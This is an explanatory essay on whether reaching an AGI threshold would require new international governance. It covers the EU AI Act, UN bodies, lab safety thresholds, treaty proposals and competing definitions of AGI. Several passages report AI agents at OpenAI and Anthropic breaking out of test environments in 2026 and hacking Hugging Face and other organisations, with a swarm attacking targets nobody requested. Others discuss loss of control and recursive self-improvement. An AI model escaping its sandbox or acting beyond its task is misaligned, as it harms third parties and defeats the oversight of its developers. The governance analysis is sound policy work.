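# Would an AGI threshold require a new form of global governance?

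## What is an AGI threshold, and how is AI governed between states today?

An AGI threshold is a proposed point in the development of artificial intelligence (AI) at which systems become capable enough to warrant different rules between states. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. Some AI developers, scholars and heads of government think that reaching the threshold will require a new kind of coordination, in which states jointly decide who may build and use the most advanced systems. Others doubt that anyone could tell when AI had crossed the threshold, or that the states that matter most would accept the new rules.

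Suppose a laboratory tells its government that a model it has not released can do the work of most experts, including lawyers, engineers, virologists and programmers. Must the government or the laboratory disclose this to anyone else, such as other governments? Who may use the model: the laboratory's own staff, the armed forces, paying customers, a hospital abroad? Who decides if the laboratory wants to sell access but the government wants secrecy, or if a rival state demands that both of them stop?

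Bello (2026) points out in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* that companies already use their most capable models internally before releasing them, or instead of releasing them. On 6 October 2026, the American company OpenAI published more than 700 mathematical manuscripts produced by "an internal frontier model" that the public could not use. Bello also cites a September paper in which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and co-authors warn that companies will first use systems that automate AI research internally, and that this automation could happen "without external visibility". If they are right, outsiders will probably be unable to see the model that crosses the threshold.

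### The terms

AGI has no agreed test, and definitions differ over which work counts and how well a machine must do it. Superintelligence, a higher bar, is AI that clearly exceeds the best human experts in almost every field. On 29 September 2026, however, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. The order's definition clause, which Bello quotes, gives the new term the same meaning as the old one, so a federal agency that writes of "super intelligence" may mean an ordinary chatbot. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

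A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It can become an ordinary model within a year or so as better ones are released.

The main product of training an AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model performs well, and anyone who has them and enough computers can run the model. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers send requests can cut a customer off. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, and after the download neither the developer nor any government can withdraw access. Publishing the weights would therefore be the laboratory's only irreversible decision.

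Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Regulators like it because developers can count it and estimate it before training ends. It measures an input to training, so it is only a rough guide to what the model can do.

### Nuclear and scientific precedents

Most proposals for governing advanced AI borrow from international nuclear institutions. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five states as nuclear powers and commits them to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members renounce nuclear weapons and gain access to civilian nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear technology and sends inspectors to check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

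European governments set up CERN, a particle physics laboratory, in 1954 to share the cost of research that no single country could afford. Each member state has one vote on its council, as the London policy institute Chatham House explains in an assessment of proposals for a "CERN for AI". CERN doesn't inspect anyone or forbid anything. People who call for a CERN for AI may therefore want a shared laboratory, while those who call for an IAEA for AI may want a corps of inspectors.

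### Rules that bind

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a binding answer to the laboratory's case. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. Article 52, as published by the European Commission, the EU's executive, requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets that condition or the developer learns that it will. The developer may argue that the model poses no systemic risk (roughly, a risk of harm on a large scale), and the Commission may also designate a model on its own initiative. Developers of these models must then take measures against risks including cyberattack, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions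 and people cannot reliably stop or correct them.

These duties carried no penalties for a year, until 2 August 2026. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission says its AI Office may now request information, request access to a model to evaluate it, require a developer to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the market. It may also impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, and a developer risks a fine just for refusing a request for information, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The rules apply to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters.

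These powers are strong on paper, but the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The AI Office prefers to try technical talks with companies before using its formal powers. The first hard case came almost at once. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers on their own) broke out of test environments at both OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic and hacked other organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In October the Commission sent both companies requests for information. Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, but on 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies.

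That dispute bears on the unreleased model. The Act exempts research activities, and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the breaches could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but legal experts doubt that the Act extends that far. Until the Commission or a court settles the point, it is unclear how far the Act's obligations apply to a model that a company keeps in-house. The Act explicitly excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not apply if the government in the example took the model for its armed forces alone.

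A more important limit of the Act for the question of a threshold is that the Commission can keep a model off the European market but cannot stop a laboratory in California or Hangzhou from building one. The Act also sets no level of capability that developers may not exceed.

Elsewhere, rules on frontier models are national, and two important ones have become looser. In 2025 the US government revoked an order that had required developers to report models trained above a set amount of computing power. China's 2023 draft rules on generative AI covered unreleased systems, but the final version exempted them. Bello gives both as examples of governments changing what their own rules cover. In September 2026 Trump brought leading technology executives together to sign an accord, which The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes as focused mainly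 on self-regulation. Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) reports that Vice President Vance presented the accord as proof that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them.

### Company policies and summits

Several developers publish safety policies built around capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a stated ability, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, that triggers stricter precautions once a model has it. These policies address the laboratory's case more directly than most laws do, because they apply to what a model can do and the company can test for that before release. But the company writes the threshold, runs the tests and may change the wording.

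For example, Bello recounts how Anthropic changed one of its own thresholds. The threshold for chemical and biological weapons was originally a model that could "significantly help" certain groups to create and deploy them. In April 2026 the company acknowledged that, on a very literal reading, its new model already met that description, but said the model fell short of the risk the threshold was meant to capture. In May it rewrote the threshold, and no outside body had to agree to the change. The first wording may have been poor, since it is difficult to draft a test for an ability that no machine yet has, and the company did disclose the problem. But the French non-profit CeSIA concluded that "A safety floor that each lab can move on its own isn't a floor." The EU's code of practice does not fully solve this problem, because it calls for risk tiers defined by capability but lets each company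 set its own.

The most visible activity between governments has been a series of AI summits, held in Britain in 2023, Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Chatham House credits the British and Korean summits with prompting Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States to set up AI safety institutes, government bodies that test models and research their risks. The summits' declarations are not binding, and neither is the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, a Finnish and Norwegian initiative of September 2026 that proposes an institution to convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

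Barbados hosted a separate Special Summit on AI Safety in November 2026. Participants urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control and proposed shared regional pools of the specialised chips that AI runs on, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The second proposal matters because many governments worry at least as much about having no access to advanced AI as about others having too much.

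### The United Nations

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus, creating two bodies for AI. The first is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity, independent of governments and companies, the United Nations stated when it launched their first report. The panel assesses evidence but does not set rules or enforce standards, according to The Next Web (2026).

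In July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned in its *Preliminary Report* that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also said that governments need evidence to govern AI well, but that it may be too late to act once the evidence is clear. This is a reason to agree in advance on what should happen at a threshold, though it does not help to identify where the threshold lies. In September the panel issued its first thematic brief, on the Hugging Face breach. The panel's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, which states must provide jointly, as well as of corporate governance. The brief does not predict a severe loss of control.

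The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is an annual meeting open to every UN member. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. It is a forum for exchange. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, write that it does not negotiate, drafts no binding treaties, and received no new money from the UN's regular budget.

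The delegations' statements in Geneva suggest that a common regime is far from their present concerns. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), a review of those statements by three legal scholars, found frequent calls for coordination but very little about a forum that would keep AI development from becoming a risk to peace or security. References to human rights divided the participants. The scholars thought universal access to the technology was the theme that could yield commitments. This is unsurprising given who owns the hardware. Camelli and de Mooij cite figures showing that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, while more than 150 countries have none.

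Both bodies are now working towards the Dialogue's second session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, for which the panel will prepare its next annual report. The co-chairs, South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must also hold consultations between governments to agree on "common understandings" before a UN review in September 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The previous chairs reported that states still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

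UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants states to move faster, and in Barbados on 23 November 2026 he asked them to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Only states can adopt such a framework. The next day he told the Security Council that cooperation should include common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

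No treaty limits how capable AI may become. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. No treaty obliges the government in the example to tell other governments what its laboratory has built. The laboratory and its government would decide between themselves who hears about the model and who may use it, apart from whatever the EU can require of a company that sells there.

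## Why might a threshold call for a new kind of coordination, and why might it not?

The case for changing the rules once AI reaches a threshold runs roughly as follows:

1. Past some level of capability, a single actor, or an AI system that nobody controls, could do irreversible harm worldwide.
2. A state's own rules do not reach actors in other countries.
3. Competition punishes any company or state that holds back alone.
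4. States therefore need joint rules that bind all of them.

The threshold matters because one laboratory's mistake could hurt everyone once AI passes it. Before then, a government that regulates AI badly mostly harms its own people, and other governments can leave it alone. Many people accept only part of the argument. They may agree that restraint requires sacrifices, for example, but want something looser than a binding treaty.

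### Who has made the argument

In the spring of 2023, three founders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, made an early case for new coordination, though their proposal concerned superintelligence rather than AGI. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, they expected the world eventually to need "something like an IAEA" for efforts above a certain threshold of capability or computing power. This authority would inspect systems, require audits and test whether developers met safety standards. The founders also suggested that governments could merge existing efforts into one project, or agree on how much frontier capability may grow each year. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*, they wanted companies and open-source projects to remain free to build models below a significant threshold.

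Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants cooperation to start earlier, before AGI arrives. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked whether he would support a pause if every other major developer agreed to one, and he replied, "I think so." He said he had always hoped that developers would collaborate as "this threshold moment of AGI" approached, perhaps in an international equivalent of CERN, and take the final steps with scientific rigour. But he said that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), a blog post, reproduces the exchange from a newsletter by the journalist Robert Wright, who remarks that it was easy for Hassabis to say he would support a pause because nobody expects the other developers to agree.

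In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He has since come to favor a slowdown for two reasons. First, AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI (researchers call this recursive self-improvement). Second, in the breach of Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack.

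Amodei asks governments to require every frontier company to give outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, the same continuing access an employee has, as Anthropic has promised to do voluntarily. He also asks them to support companies in democratic countries that want to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked" progress, because some of that coordination is legally difficult. He says the United States and other democracies should try to coordinate with authoritarian governments too, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

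However, Amodei thinks the slowdown should be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian regimes, chiefly China. He wants to protect that lead by denying China AI chips and the equipment to make them. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) objects that such recommendations inflame relations with the country whose cooperation the United States most needs. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation that would include risk assessments, audits and "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He therefore wants binding rules at home and whatever international agreements other governments will accept and can prove they are keeping.

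Lab employees had already made a similar request. IFP, a Washington think tank, reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 of them asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

The broadest appeal from governments is the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on 21 September. Leaders and ministers of 21 countries signed it, along with the European Commission, but the United States and China did not, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported. The signatories make three requests:

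- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by experts with enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

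In the last request, the signatories name no thresholds and do not say what states must do once they convene. The tests they ask companies to run before deployment may also come too late for a model that a laboratory already uses internally. But the signatories accept the central idea that a change in what AI can do should lead states to respond together.

Many of these advocates have something to gain. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) says that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which already does much of the testing it wants the law to require of its rivals. Most of the governments behind the Call have no leading laboratory, and an institution that convenes states would give them a say they now lack. These interests are a reason to check the argument step by step, but they do not refute it.

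### Do the premises hold?

The claim about irreversible worldwide harm is a forecast. Amodei worried in September that within six to twelve months, a more capable version of the swarm in the Hugging Face breach could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers). He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. That would be a disaster on the scale of a large war or financial crisis, but societies recover from those. Irreversible harm would require something worse, such as an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control.

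The Club of Rome's opinion article *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) stresses that AGI could be dangerous without any human misuse. It also calls loss of control "inevitable" unless states regulate, but the evidence it offers is a survey in which half of AI researchers put the chance of human extinction from uncontrolled AI at 10% or more. A 10% chance of extinction would justify a great deal of precaution, but it doesn't show that loss of control is inevitable. The amount of harm also depends on the defences a system meets. A model that could cripple hospitals in March might achieve little in September if the hospitals have repaired their software, so no level of capability is dangerous under all conditions.

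National rules can restrain some AI developers abroad, but not all of them. *How to not build AGI* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that a developer can usually get around a local ban by moving. But the EU's AI Act already applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe, and the United States restricts exports of AI chips. Aguirre also points out that the most capable systems need huge amounts of specialised hardware, which is expensive and extremely difficult to manufacture. States that control this hardware can therefore hold back developers abroad without a treaty. However, they cannot easily stop a rival that makes its own chips, and export controls do not restrain the state that imposes them.

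An agreement between just the American and Chinese governments might cover nearly all frontier development, because companies from those two countries run most of the world's AI data centres. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, a reply to Amodei, argues that governance of risks on this scale cannot stop at the boundary of a single coalition, and that the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks should be central to setting standards. This is a good argument about fairness and who bears the danger, but a weaker one for needing those states in an agreement to cover frontier development, since many of them have no frontier developer to restrain.

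The claim about competition fits two different situations. In both, two laboratories would rather slow down together than race together. If each would still race while the other slowed down, in order to capture the market, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to slow down is unlikely to hold without penalties. If each would slow down provided it could be sure the other was doing the same, they have only an assurance problem, and reliable inspection might be enough. Hassabis's answer at Davos fits the assurance problem, and so does Amodei's plan, at least among companies in democracies. But such statements are weak evidence of what a company would do. Karpf notes that Amodei is not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

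Amodei offers evidence that one party's restraint can spread. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He adds that after Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, the White House's accord with the industry recommended similar steps. This mechanism probably works best for measures that require little sacrifice and that recruits can see. It seems very unlikely to persuade a competitor to give up six months of progress, and it would not influence a military laboratory in another country.

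Amodei's ceiling on how far the democracies can slow down alone is the length of their lead. If that lead were eight months, they could slow down by eight months in total before their rivals drew level. Amodei hopes to gain "even an extra year or two" for safety research, which on these figures would require China's cooperation. Competition therefore does penalize unilateral restraint once the slowdown uses up the lead.

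Even if all this is right, states might not need one binding regime. They could agree on something narrower. According to Shultz, Amodei thinks the United States and China could probably sign a treaty against using AI to make biological weapons, and the two governments have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents. States could also divide the work among several bodies. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick expect a collection of overlapping institutions rather than a "single, tidy, institutional solution".

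The argument is also incomplete, because joint rules help only if the parties can recognise the threshold and catch anyone who cheats. A state that secretly breaks a treaty while the others obey it may gain the lead that the treaty was meant to prevent.

### A trigger or a prohibition

People who accept the argument still disagree about what should happen at the threshold. OpenAI's founders and the signatories of the Call would let development continue past it, but only under inspection or after states have met. Others want to ban anyone from crossing it.

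Aguirre, a physicist, separates developments that states must prohibit from those they must manage. His main candidate for prohibition is a runaway to superintelligence. General and powerful systems short of that already exist, and he would leave them to strong institutions that can deal with grey areas. He thinks a prohibition is practical because developers know only one way to build the systems it would cover, through enormous and costly computations, and in a sense it is easy not to do something so difficult. But he doubts that companies would stop by themselves, so governments would have to stop them, and international agreements would have to restrain the governments.

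A prohibition needs a much sharper definition than a trigger does. If states set a trigger too low, their officials attend some unnecessary meetings. If they set a prohibition too low, they may lose medicines and other benefits for as long as it lasts, and if they set it too high, it takes effect only after the danger has arrived. Aguirre therefore wants the definition of anything prohibited to be as crisp as possible.

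*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a conditional ban. A coalition led by the United States and China would halt dangerous advances until development could proceed without catastrophic risks, while people kept access to today's safe applications. This answers the complaint that a ban would give up the benefits of AI for ever, but someone would have to show that a system nobody has yet built would be safe. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot".

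Amodei rejects a halt because authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise about safety. He and the prohibitionists therefore disagree largely about whether safety research can keep up and whether rivals would stop too. His proposal to limit the speed of progress is also practical because states could apply a speed limit without agreeing on the exact point at which AI becomes too dangerous, though they would still need a way to measure speed.

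### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of an AGI threshold. They call AI "normal" in the same sense as electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything, but over decades and under human control.

Their argument depends on separating the stages by which a technology affects the world. Researchers invent a method, such as a better way to train models. Developers turn it into useful products. People and organisations adopt these products and rearrange their work around them, which usually takes the longest. Factory owners, for example, gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they redesigned their factories around electric power. Similarly, an AI model may improve enormously in a month, but a hospital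 that buys it needs longer to test it, retrain staff and settle who is liable for mistakes.

In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the first atomic bombs, whose effects everyone could see and whose strategic consequences were immediate. They expect nothing similar from AGI, because a model's effects depend on what people do with it. If a company announced tomorrow that it had built AGI, a government would learn very little about which policy to adopt.

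They also question whether intelligence alone makes a system powerful. An AI system's power depends partly on the permissions, money and equipment that people give it, and organisations can limit these in many ways, including access controls, audits and continuous monitoring. They do not think competition always rewards recklessness, either. In the American market for self-driving taxis, regulators and customers punished the less careful company. Cruise lost its permit in California after a serious accident in 2023 and later closed its service, while its more cautious competitor Waymo expanded.

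They prefer policies that build resilience, meaning the capacity to prevent harm from spreading and to recover from it. A government can pay for better software security, monitor disease outbreaks and require companies to report incidents without deciding whether AGI has arrived. They are wary of restricting who may have advanced AI, because restrictions become harder to enforce as the cost of reproducing a model falls. Restrictions also concentrate the technology in a few hands, so that a single theft, failure or abuse of power does more damage. If the feared threshold never comes, resilience policies will still have improved defences against hackers and epidemics, whereas restrictions might leave the world with a powerful authority it did not need.

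Existing institutions could do more. Karpf, who is no defender of the industry, cites Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who says the agency could be much more aggressive in enforcing rules and holding AI companies liable for harm. He also points out that supervisors inside banks are effective because governments require them and can impose heavy fines. Without such requirements and penalties, he expects embedded evaluators at AI companies to resemble Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at the energy company Enron.

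Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) point out in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. But states created special international bodies for both, so these precedents support adapting existing institutions less than they might seem to.

### What the progress of 2026 changes

Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models could barely write a coherent line of code four years ago and now write most of the code at major AI companies. This progress makes it much easier to believe that AI will match experts across most intellectual work. It does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because their claim is about how long new capabilities take to affect the world, not whether models will keep improving.

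Two developments of 2026 fit their argument less well, because in both cases that time was very short. The first is AI's contribution to AI research. A laboratory can use its own model to work on the next one immediately, without waiting for a hospital to adopt it or a regulator to approve it. The second is the breach of Hugging Face, in which the agents did their damage during testing, before any customer had adopted them. Attackers also don't have to retrain staff or settle questions of liability.

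The same breach also gives their side some support. Amodei acknowledges that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, and the European Commission used existing law to demand answers from the companies. Defenders can also use AI, which Amodei expects to be among the best tools against AI that people build carelessly or use maliciously. Faster research also does not remove every delay outside the laboratory. A new drug still has to go through clinical trials, however quickly an AI system designs it.

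The progress of 2026 therefore weakens the assumption that AI's effects will always arrive slowly enough for institutions to adapt. It gives less support to the idea of a single threshold, because automated research has been speeding up gradually, and a system may be able to carry out dangerous cyberattacks long before it can do most of a lawyer's work. The evidence supports early international rules on particular activities, such as automated AI research and cyberattacks, more than a general change in governance when AI becomes AGI.

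### Timing

If governments negotiate well before a threshold, they must ask companies and voters to make sacrifices over a danger few people have seen. They may also write poor rules, since nobody has yet studied the systems those rules would cover. By Amodei's account, for example, a pause in 2023 would have given researchers time but little worth studying.

If states wait until a model crosses a threshold to begin negotiating, they will start at a difficult time. The state with the most capable system will have the most to lose from sharing control, and its rivals will have the strongest reason to catch up before negotiating. After the first atomic bombs, it took 12 years to found the IAEA and 25 to bring the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty into force.

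States could reduce the problem by agreeing in advance on what crossing the threshold would trigger. As long as nobody knows which state will cross first, each has some reason to want rules it could accept if it were behind. As a modest start, IFP recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to draft guidelines for rapid growth in capability and prepare verification methods. Neither country would have to slow down yet, but both could do so sooner if they decided to. The Toda Peace Institute article calls for the UN General Assembly to begin a process on verification before the next major leap in capability.

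Even these preparations may move more slowly than the technology. Amodei's warning about a swarm covers a period of six to twelve months that ends in September 2027. The UN's Global Dialogue will meet only once before then, and the framework Guterres requested is not due until November.

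## Is there a definition of AGI that governments could act on?

If states agree in advance on what should happen at an AGI threshold, they must also agree on how to tell that someone has crossed it. The term's meaning matters more in a treaty than in a company's advertising, because it might determine whether inspectors may enter a building or whether a laboratory must stop a project worth billions.

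A definition that governments could act on has to meet three requirements. Governments must be able to tell, from evidence they can all obtain, whether a system meets the definition. They must agree on who decides when they interpret that evidence differently. And developers must not be able to avoid the definition by describing or packaging the same system differently.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does well on all of them. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that manufactured and exploded "a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device" before 1 January 1967. Other countries can detect an explosion with seismographs and air samples, and the fixed date leaves very little to decide. Because the definition includes any "other nuclear explosive device", a state can't avoid it by calling its bomb something else. India, which never joined the treaty, described its first test,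 in 1974, as a peaceful nuclear explosion.

### Definitions that researchers use

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", a grid that grades AI systems by performance and generality rather than simply classing them as AGI or not. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) summarises the six levels, from no AI at Level 0 to superhuman AI at Level 5. At Level 4, "Virtuoso", a system performs at least as well as the 99th percentile of skilled adults. Deep Blue and AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at chess and Go, reached that level only in their own games. The level closest to the usual idea of AGI is "Competent", which requires performance at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most cognitive tasks.

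Before governments could use the grid, somebody would have to choose the tasks and find the skilled adults. If the task is to translate a Finnish contract into English, the model could be compared with professional legal translators or with anyone who speaks both languages. It might well beat most of the bilingual speakers and lose to most of the translators. The 2024 summary calls it "challenging to pinpoint the exact stage" that the models of the time had reached. Researchers at Google DeepMind returned to the problem in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which proposes a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that AGI should match. They write that the lack of empirical grounding makes it difficult for policymakers to craft effective governance.

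*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues, October 2025), the most precise attempt so far, defines AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as a well-educated adult's. Its 33 authors include Bengio, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's claims, so people with very different views of AI can agree on a definition. The paper tests for ten broad abilities taken from a theory of human intelligence, including mathematics, working memory, visual processing and speed, each worth 10% of the score. A system that scores 100% is AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories.

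This is an advance for anyone who wants a trigger, because two governments could run the same tests and compare their results. But developers could design systems to avoid the trigger. If states decided to act once a system scored above 90%, a developer could build one that earned full marks for nine abilities but had no long-term memory. It would score exactly 90%, so states would not act. Customers could then connect it to a database where it keeps notes in place of the missing memory.

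How to combine the scores is also a choice. A simple average reflects total ability, while the geometric mean (here, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together) penalizes gaps, so GPT-5's single zero would make its overall score zero. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), which appeared the same month, offers another measure. Negotiators would have to pick one method, and each would know beforehand which one would spare their own country's laboratories from the threshold.

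Aguirre takes AGI to stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence, and would prohibit outright any system that combines high levels of all three. Developers could still build many other systems, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins extremely well but does little else and does not act on its own. The definition also comes close to what people fear, which is a capable system that can pursue goals in many fields without a person directing it.

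However, autonomy depends on more than a model's weights. A customer can turn a model that only answers questions into an agent by adding a fairly short program that runs the model's commands and feeds the results back to it. The laboratory could still truthfully say it had sold a model without autonomy. States would also have to set three thresholds instead of one, since autonomy, generality and intelligence all come in degrees.

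Even Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, define AGI differently. Legg uses "Minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do. Hassabis reserves "AGI" for a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, including those of the greatest scientists. He has suggested training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Hardly any human could pass that test. If a treaty referred to "AGI" without defining it, Google DeepMind could in good faith say either that a system met the threshold or that it did not.

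### A contract that depended on AGI

Microsoft and OpenAI have tried using AGI as a legal trigger. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. For years, their agreement provided that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause from beginning to end.

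OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is hard to apply because "most" could refer to occupations, hours or wages. According to documents that The Information reported on in December 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on a more concrete definition in 2023. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

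An accountant could at least begin to answer that question, but the answer would be of little use to a government worried about safety. A company might make $100 billion by showing people advertisements through a mediocre model, while a laboratory might make nothing from a far more capable model that it kept to itself.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). Once the panel had verified one, OpenAI could stop paying Microsoft a share of its revenue. Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods at the same point, or in 2030 if that came first. OpenAI's announcement gave no definition of AGI for the panel to apply.

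The panel's task also began only after OpenAI declared AGI. OpenAI had a strong reason to do so, since the declaration would free it from obligations. Under a treaty that restricts AGI, a laboratory would have the opposite incentive. A laboratory that had to stop work after declaring AGI would probably keep concluding that its models fell slightly short. An international panel would therefore need the power to open a case itself and enough access to know when to do so.

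In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft stated that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. Two months later, they appear to have dropped both. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that its payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft would keep a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but it would no longer be exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI, and Willison concludes that the clause no longer applies. *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reported in July that the companies had revised their terms again, but the April agreement had already ended Microsoft's exclusivity.

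Two companies with a great deal of money at stake thus replaced AGI as a criterion with calendar dates and a cap. They may have done this to plan their finances rather than because AGI cannot be defined, and OpenAI cited "greater predictability". But governments and laboratories want predictability too, and a treaty would have to work between parties that trust each other less than these two did.

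### Two American definitions of superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026, but it has not become law. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes two ways for a system to count as superintelligence. A system qualifies if its abilities match or exceed human ones "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if it could easily be modified to have such abilities. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing the US government. People who violate the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

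The bill's wording also covers a system that merely matches people across a broad range of tasks, so it would in effect ban AGI as well. The drafting is otherwise sensible. The definition includes systems that someone could easily modify to meet it, so a developer could not escape the ban by filtering out an ability that an engineer could quickly restore. The bill would also create a cabinet-level agency, with a board of expert advisers, to apply the rules.

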